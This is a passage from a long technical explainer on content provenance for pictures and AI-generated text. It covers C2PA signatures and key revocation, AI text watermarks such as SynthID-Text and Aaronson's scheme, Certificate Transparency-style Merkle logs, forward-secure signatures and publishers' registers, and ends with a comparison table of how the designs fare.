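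For AI-generated text, lapsing signatures would create a larger problem than the one they solve. An email's signature ties its words to a named account, but a signature from Fabrikam's chatbot would tie them only to a model. A leaked answer therefore wouldn't prove who had asked for it unless Fabrikam had also signed the prompt or the user's name. But if Fabrikam published its old secret keys, anyone could sign a novelist's chapter or a minister's speech as the chatbot's work. Labels meant for the public therefore need lasting signatures, and providers can protect users better by leaving personal data out of the record. Lapsing signatures make more sense for private transcripts that include the user's side of the conversation.

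### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark avoids the copying problem because it has no separate record to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they follow the pattern.

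Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose rule is simpler to show. For each candidate word w, the program computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding words and w. If the model gives w the probability p, the program picks the word with the largest value of:

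r^(1/p)

Without the key, each word still appears to come up with its usual probability. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the program simply picks the one with the larger r. A detector with the key recomputes r for every word in the text and adds up:

score = sum of −ln(1 − r)

Ordinary text scores 1 per word on average. If every word were an even choice between two, watermarked text would average 1.5. Over 200 words, watermarked text would average 300 and ordinary text 200, and chance typically moves the ordinary score by only about 14. Over 20 words, the averages would be 30 and 20, with a typical variation of 4.5, which is too close for a confident verdict. Real text is harder to identify because many words aren't free choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", whatever its r.

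For the same reason, the watermark is weak in computer code and in text that Claude has only proofread. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove it completely, but rewriting every word will. The watermark also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### What a leaked watermark key allows

In this kind of watermark, the same key makes the mark and detects it, as in Canon's old cameras. Somebody who stole it could do three things:

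- find out which texts probably came from the provider's model, including ones whose authors had not disclosed it;
- remove the mark efficiently, by replacing words that have a high r with synonyms that have a low one;
- forge the mark, by choosing words with a high r, and so make a human author's work or a piece of propaganda look like the model's output.

A crude forgery doesn't require the key. Puccetti points out that a watermark that survives editing also survives malicious editing, so someone can change a few words in a harmless watermarked answer and attribute the result to the provider. Adding a C2PA record doesn't prevent this, because the forger can remove the record first.

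No CA can revoke a watermark key, because no certificate ties the key to a holder or a period. The provider can switch to a new key for new text, but it must decide whether its detector should keep checking for the old one. Forgeries will pass if it does, and every genuine text marked with the old key will lose its label if it doesn't. The mark contains no trusted date that could distinguish genuine texts from forgeries, although an independently archived copy of a text might supply one. A provider that runs the only detector does have an advantage over a camera maker, because it can withdraw a key everywhere at once.

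Changing keys regularly would limit the loss but would make detection somewhat less accurate. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000 with each key, and the errors are independent across keys, trying ten keys raises the rate to about one in 100.

Cryptographers have also designed watermarks that anyone can check. The program generates a stretch of text, signs its hash with a secret key, and hides the bits of the signature in its choice of the words that follow. A checker extracts those bits and tests them with the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. A CA could certify such a key and revoke it, and a publisher could time-stamp the text. But a common type of signature is 512 bits long, so hiding it at one bit every three words would take about 1,500 words of text. Changing a single word in the signed stretch would also invalidate the signature, much as it would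 invalidate a C2PA record. Puccetti finds the same trade-off across text marking in general, where marks that are hard to remove are easier to forge, and vice versa.

### Text marking in 2026

Providers began marking text widely in 2026, mainly because of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It also requires signatories to sign and time-stamp their metadata. C2PA leaves time-stamps optional, so a provider that follows the Code should avoid the early failures that affected pictures without time-stamps.

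Anthropic signed the Code in July, along with about 190 others. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for its current models and many older ones. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. The watermarks apply worldwide because Anthropic didn't yet have a lasting way to limit them by region. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude produces, such as PNG and JPEG images, but doesn't hide them in the text itself.

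Google watermarks text from its Gemini app and website, according to the proofreading company Vappingo. OpenAI, which came later, mentioned C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in its guidance for European customers and offered a web page for checking content. On 5 October it announced a separate text watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Timewell (2026) described the rollout a month later as starting in the EU. The transition period for systems already on the market ran until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

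Most readers still can't check text watermarks. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to look for a signed record in a file, but the company's watermark detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations. Keeping the detector private makes it harder for forgers to test their work. It also means that readers have to send the text to the provider, which a C2PA check doesn't require. If the provider closes and its key is lost, nobody will be able to check old text.

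## Designs that depend less on revocation

Revocation works only if somebody discovers a problem, a CA acts on it and validators find out. Several other designs try to limit the damage when that doesn't happen, and four events test how well they do it:

- A thief copies the photo agency's key on 1 May 2025, and the agency finds out on 1 July.
- An attacker gets a phone or server to sign false pictures without copying its key.
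- An authority fails, because somebody steals its key or because it closes.
- Somebody checks a picture from 2025 in 2055.

As before, the agency signed genuine pictures on 10 April and 10 June, and the thief signed a forgery on 10 June. Any revocation date that invalidates the forgery also invalidates the agency's June picture.

### One key for each picture

Google's Pixel 10 uses each signing key for a single picture, and Google's CA certifies every key. Because the phone can sign pictures offline, it presumably keeps a stock of certified keys.

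Lynch and Hanna present this mainly as a privacy measure. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could tell from the public keys that two pictures came from the same phone. That would identify somebody who posted one picture under their own name and another anonymously. Records of certificate requests at the CA could reveal similar links, so Google's CA checks the device instead of a user account, and Google says it doesn't log internet addresses or anything else that could tie a certificate to a person. The keys therefore can't link two pictures, although other clues, such as the noise pattern of the camera's sensor, still might.

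Single-use keys also reduce the number of genuine pictures that a revocation invalidates. When the thief copied the agency's only key, dating the revocation to 1 May invalidated about 12,000 genuine pictures. If the thief had instead copied ten unused keys from a phone, they could still have signed any number of forgeries, because a validator looking at one picture can't tell whether the same key has signed others. But revoking those ten certificates would invalidate all the forgeries and at most ten genuine pictures.

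The scheme fails if an attacker controls the phone and the CA keeps certifying its keys, as in the 2026 Android demonstration. Seven months earlier, Young and colleagues had called secure signing "relatively tractable" on current phones, partly because of remote attestation. An attacker who defeats attestation can get a new certificate for every fake, so each revocation affects only one fake. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that forgers wouldn't need their own compromised phone, since a website could send their images to someone else's and return them signed.

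To cut off such a phone without identifying it, Google would have to refuse certificates to every phone with the same weakness, including those of honest owners. Google could also limit how many certificates each phone gets. Cryptographers have designed anonymous tokens that can enforce such a limit without revealing which phone made the request, but the limit would not stop a forger who needs only one certificate for one important fake.

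Single-use keys wouldn't help if somebody stole the CA's own key, and a check in 2055 would still depend on a trusted time-stamp.

### A new key every morning

The agency could get some of the same benefit from certificates that last a day. Chuat and colleagues consider proxy certificates one of the two most promising approaches for websites. These are short-lived certificates that the holder of an ordinary certificate issues for its own use, without asking a CA each time. The agency could keep its main key on a computer with no network connection and give each camera a new key and certificate every morning.

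A thief who copied one camera's key on 1 May could not then have used it to sign the June forgery, because the certificate would have expired that night. A forgery that the thief signed and time-stamped on 1 May would still pass, but the agency could revoke that day's certificate and invalidate only that camera's pictures from that day. The protection is weaker for a photographer who leaves for a week with seven keys in the camera, since a thief could copy all seven. The design doesn't protect against someone who can get into the agency's office every morning.

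Validators would have to change too. Under the usual X.509 rules, a certificate like the agency's can't be used to issue others.

### Public logs

A public log lets outsiders see what a CA or the holder of a key has signed. Google developed the best-known example, Certificate Transparency, after break-ins like the one at DigiNotar. Anyone can read the logs, and operators can't change or remove old entries without leaving evidence. When a CA submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time.

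The logs use a Merkle tree, which makes it possible to prove that an entry is present without sending the whole log. Suppose a log has eight entries, a to h. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

ab = H(H(a), H(b)), and likewise for cd, ef and gh

abcd = H(ab, cd), and likewise for efgh

root = H(abcd, efgh)

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes H(d), ab and efgh. The checker hashes c and combines the result with H(d) to get cd, then with ab to get abcd, and then with efgh to get the root. If this root matches the one the operator signed, c is in the tree. Nobody could build such a proof for a missing entry without finding two different inputs with the same hash.

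Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, and these take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log that grew by a billion entries a day for 30 years would need 44 hashes, or 1,408 bytes. A provenance record could easily hold a proof of that size, so a validator could check the proof without contacting the log.

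A similar proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the agency and a different one to everybody else, so people who monitor a log need to compare the roots they receive.

A log of certificates would help the agency find any that a CA had issued to an impostor. It wouldn't expose the June forgery, because the thief used the agency's genuine certificate. Exposing that forgery would also take a log of signatures, like the one proposed for signed software, and validators would have to reject any picture that wasn't in it.

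Sigstore, a free service for signing software, logs both. It works like this:

1. A developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub.
2. The developer's computer creates a key pair, and Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that names the account and lasts ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the program, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
4. The computer discards the secret key.

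Anyone who later installs the program checks that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, and that the certificate names the expected account. A thief who finds a copy of the key the next day can't use it to make valid new signatures, so there is seldom a reason to revoke a certificate. But a thief who takes over the account can get new certificates, so the developer has to guard the account instead of a key.

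### Who watches the log

If the agency's pictures had needed log entries, software that compared the log with the agency's own list every hour would have found the forgery on 10 June, three weeks before the agency learned of the theft. Without that check, the entry would only have helped the forgery pass as genuine, because a proof of inclusion shows that a signature is public but not who made it.

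Monitoring works best for an organisation that signs in its own name and keeps good records. It would do little for Pixel photographs, because the entries wouldn't identify the phone, so its owner couldn't recognise an extra one. And the owner of a compromised phone may be the forger. Even a large agency might need help if the log grew by a billion entries a day, since downloading one 32-byte hash for each would take 32 GB daily. Most publishers would have to rely on a monitoring company to search the log.

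Logging also reduces privacy. Chuat and colleagues note that Certificate Transparency discloses the names of subdomains that organisations may have wanted to keep private. Sigstore's log permanently shows the email addresses of developers who sign in with them. A log of picture hashes wouldn't reveal the pictures, but if it named the signers, a government could see that an agency had signed 300 pictures during a protest, even if the agency hadn't published any. Anyone with a leaked copy of a picture could also look up when the agency signed it.

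A log can fail as an authority too, if its operator closes it or somebody steals its signing key. Publishing the root widely protects against both. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a hash of its time-stamp records in the *New York Times* in 1995, and libraries would still have those issues if the company disappeared. An owner who had kept a picture's proof of inclusion could check it against such a root in 2055, as long as the hash function was still secure.

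### Forward-secure signatures

With an ordinary key, a thief can sign a forgery today and date it to last year. Anderson (2002), in *Two remarks on public key cryptology*, recalls proposing a remedy at a conference in 1997, and Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, developed it into a design with a proof of security. The public key stays the same, but the signer replaces the secret key at the end of each period, for example every night:

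SKᵢ₊₁ = f(SKᵢ)

The function f is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The signer erases each old key after computing the new one. Each signature includes its period number, which the validator uses with the public key. A thief who copies SKᵢ can compute all later keys but no earlier ones.

*On the Performance, Feasibility, and Use of Forward-Secure Signatures* (Cronin, Jamin and colleagues) describes a simple forward-secure scheme that needs no special mathematics. The signer creates all the key pairs in advance, publishes the public keys and erases each secret key when its period ends. Changing keys daily for ten years would take about 3,650 public keys, or 117 KB at 32 bytes each, which is too much for a certificate. In a more practical version, the signer arranges the public keys in a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. Each signature then carries that day's public key and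 a 384-byte proof made up of 12 hashes.

The extra computing is usually small. Cronin and colleagues found that the best scheme for a given use was often about as fast as ordinary signatures and at worst two to four times slower, though a badly chosen one could be slower by orders of magnitude. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (2025) cites a scheme called Pixel (unrelated to Google's phone) that could change keys every second for 136 years with a secret key of only 43 KB. The cryptocurrency network Cardano already uses forward-secure signatures, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026).

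*Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the idea to records of how an AI model was trained. Each record contains the public key for the next one. The signer uses each secret key for only one step and derives the next from a hash of it. An auditor follows the chain of keys from the beginning. This method suits a training run better than a news photograph, which people usually check on its own.

### What a thief can still sign

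If the agency had changed its key every night, the thief would have had the key for 1 May 2025 and could have computed all the later ones. The main advantage over an ordinary key is that the agency's picture from 10 April would be safe even without a time-stamp, because the thief couldn't sign for that date.

The two June pictures would still look equally genuine, and the agency would have to cancel both. *Strong Forward Security* criticises earlier forward-secure designs for leaving the period between a theft and its discovery exposed in this way. The agency would also need to know the date of the theft before it could tell validators which signatures to reject.

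Forward security depends on the signer destroying every copy of the old keys, as Cronin and colleagues stress. A forgotten backup from January would let a thief sign for every day since. Changing keys can also be difficult on small devices. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists managing changing keys as a practical limit of similar methods for protecting audit logs. A camera that is switched off for a month can't replace its key, so a thief who opened it at the end of the month could sign for any of those days.

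A dishonest signer can keep the old keys and backdate a picture later, so the period number can't replace a time-stamp when viewers don't trust the signer. But if the signer did erase the old keys, forward security prevents a different kind of dishonesty. Cronin and colleagues describe someone who tries to get out of a contract by deliberately leaking their own key and calling the signature a forgery. A minister's office could try the same with an embarrassing photograph it had signed. With a forward-secure key, a leak in May would give the office no excuse for disowning a picture it signed in April.

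Later designs also protect against forgeries dated after a theft. *SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) divides the secrets between the signer and a separate "home base". The signer can sign alone but needs the base to move to the next period. If the agency kept the base in its office, a thief who copied a camera's key on 1 May could sign only for that day. But a photographer who couldn't reach the office couldn't sign from the next day on. Libert, Quisquater and Yung work on designs that add a secret derived from a password. The device can update its encrypted key without the password but can't sign without it, so a thief who copies only the stored key can't sign.

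Forward-secure signatures don't stop an attacker who controls the device and signs with its current key. They can help when somebody steals a CA's key, if the CA itself uses them. Cronin and colleagues suggest that the CA sign a certificate, replace its own key and only then release the certificate. Someone who stole the CA's key in 2027 then couldn't make a certificate that appeared to date from 2025, so C2PA could reject the CA's later certificates and keep accepting pictures signed under the earlier ones. This wouldn't have helped with eMudhra's keys, because anyone could guess them as soon as eMudhra made them.

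By the time of a check in 2055, somebody may have broken the signature algorithm, which would let them forge signatures for any period. An archive would therefore have to protect the evidence with renewed time-stamps, as it would for an ordinary signature. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* describes a quantum-resistant version of the Pixel scheme as an open problem, although some hash-based designs are already forward-secure. C2PA would have to add either kind of scheme to its permitted algorithms, because none of the seven in version 2.3 is forward-secure.

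### Records kept by the publisher

A publisher can also keep a register of what it has released, so readers don't have to rely on its key alone. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that Microsoft built before C2PA published its first specification. The publisher signs a provenance record, enters its hash in a shared ledger and gets a signed receipt. A separate database lets a browser look up the record from a hash of the file or from a watermark, so the browser may still find the record after a social network strips it from the file. A consortium of publishers and technology companies would govern the ledger by voting.

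The publisher can withdraw a single picture by adding a ledger entry that cancels the original entry, which it can't delete. The database then removes the record. If the agency found the thief's June forgery in the ledger, it could cancel that entry and keep its own June picture. For this to work after the CA had revoked the agency's certificate, validators would have to accept the surviving ledger entry as sufficient evidence.

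A reader can check a receipt without contacting the ledger, which is fast and private, but a receipt from 10 June still passes after the agency cancels the entry in July. A browser that checked only the receipt would accept the forgery, much as a C2PA validator accepts an old "good" answer attached to a picture. To learn of the cancellation, the browser would have to query the service or download a list of withdrawn items in advance, as Firefox does for certificates with CRLite.

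England and colleagues also expect that publishers will often use the same certificate to sign records and to log in to the service. A thief who copied the certificate's private key could then sign and register a forgery. If publishers kept a separate login key on another computer, the thief would have to steal both keys.

The prototype's ledger was fast enough for the load England and colleagues expected. They planned for up to a billion new entries a day, or about 11,600 a second, and the slowest configuration they tested handled 30,000 a second. Their estimate for the database is less convincing. They assume that 10,000 publishers each upload 100 ten-minute videos a day, which the system divides into ten-second pieces. That makes 22 billion pieces a year, and an index with 64 bytes for each would take up 1.4 TB, which fits on one large machine. But they also expect distributors to make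 99 re-encoded versions of each video, all with different hashes. Including those raises the total to 2.2 trillion pieces and about 140 TB a year. Many machines could hold that, but somebody would have to pay for them for as long as people wanted to check the videos.

### Camera makers' services for newsrooms

Canon now sells news organisations a related service, the Authenticity Imaging System. Canon (2026) announced that it would start in May in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras. The system manages provenance records, issues certificates, adds trusted time-stamps and lets newsrooms check a picture's history before they publish it. Photobohemian's *Is This Photo Manipulated?* describes a web tool that adds a time-stamp to a picture that doesn't have one.

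Canon compares the system to "a kind of digital ledger", but neither of its descriptions includes a way to withdraw individual pictures. If newsrooms can't do that, the system lacks the main advantage of Microsoft's proposal. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also includes a paid website where news organisations can check pictures from its cameras.

Services like these can stop with little warning. RedShark News' *Canon adds C2PA compliance, rolls out firmware for nine cameras* reported in May 2026 that Nikon still hadn't restored the service it had suspended the previous September. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes a smaller failure in an earlier trial with photographs taken in Ukraine in 2023. Reuters, Canon and the Starling Lab, a research group, recorded the pictures and later edits on several public ledgers. A public tool for one of the ledgers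 unexpectedly stopped working, and the team had to switch to others quickly. It had also registered the original files on other ledgers and stored copies on three separate networks, so it didn't depend on any one of them.

If a publisher closes, an institution has to preserve its register so that people can still check pictures against it in 2055. A national library could hold a copy, and saved roots of the register's Merkle tree would show whether anyone had altered it. The library would also need to keep the cancellations, because publishers can withdraw genuine pictures for bad reasons. If a ministry cancelled an embarrassing photograph, Microsoft's ledger would still show the original entry and the cancellation, but a viewer whose browser consulted only the database would find nothing.

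### Results of the four tests

A device that signs anything is the hardest case for all these designs. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes hardware that protects the picture from the sensor to the signature. Without such hardware, a publisher's register helps most, because an editor can examine a picture before registering it and withdraw it later.

The agency could combine several designs, for example by changing its keys daily, logging its signatures and keeping a register. It would detect a key theft sooner, and the theft would affect fewer pictures, but more services would have to keep running until 2055 or leave records that are still usable then.

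| Design | Theft discovered late | Device that signs anything | Failed authority | Check in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per picture | Revoking the stolen keys cancels few genuine pictures | Fails while the CA keeps certifying the device's keys | A thief with the CA's key can certify any number of forgeries | Needs a time-stamp that an archive has renewed |
| One-day certificates | Each stolen key works for one day | Fails while the device keeps getting new keys | Same as above | Same as above |
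| Public log of signatures | A watchful owner finds the forgery early | Helps only if somebody recognises the false entry | Exposes false certificates if somebody watches; the log itself can also fail | Works if somebody kept the proof and the root, and the hash function is still secure |
| Forward-secure signatures | Saves pictures from before the theft, but not those made after it | Fails | Saves older certificates if the CA uses the method too | Needs a time-stamp that an archive has renewed |
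| Publisher's register | The publisher can withdraw the forgery alone | The publisher can withdraw a fake once somebody finds it | Lookups stop if the service closes | Works if an institution preserved the register |
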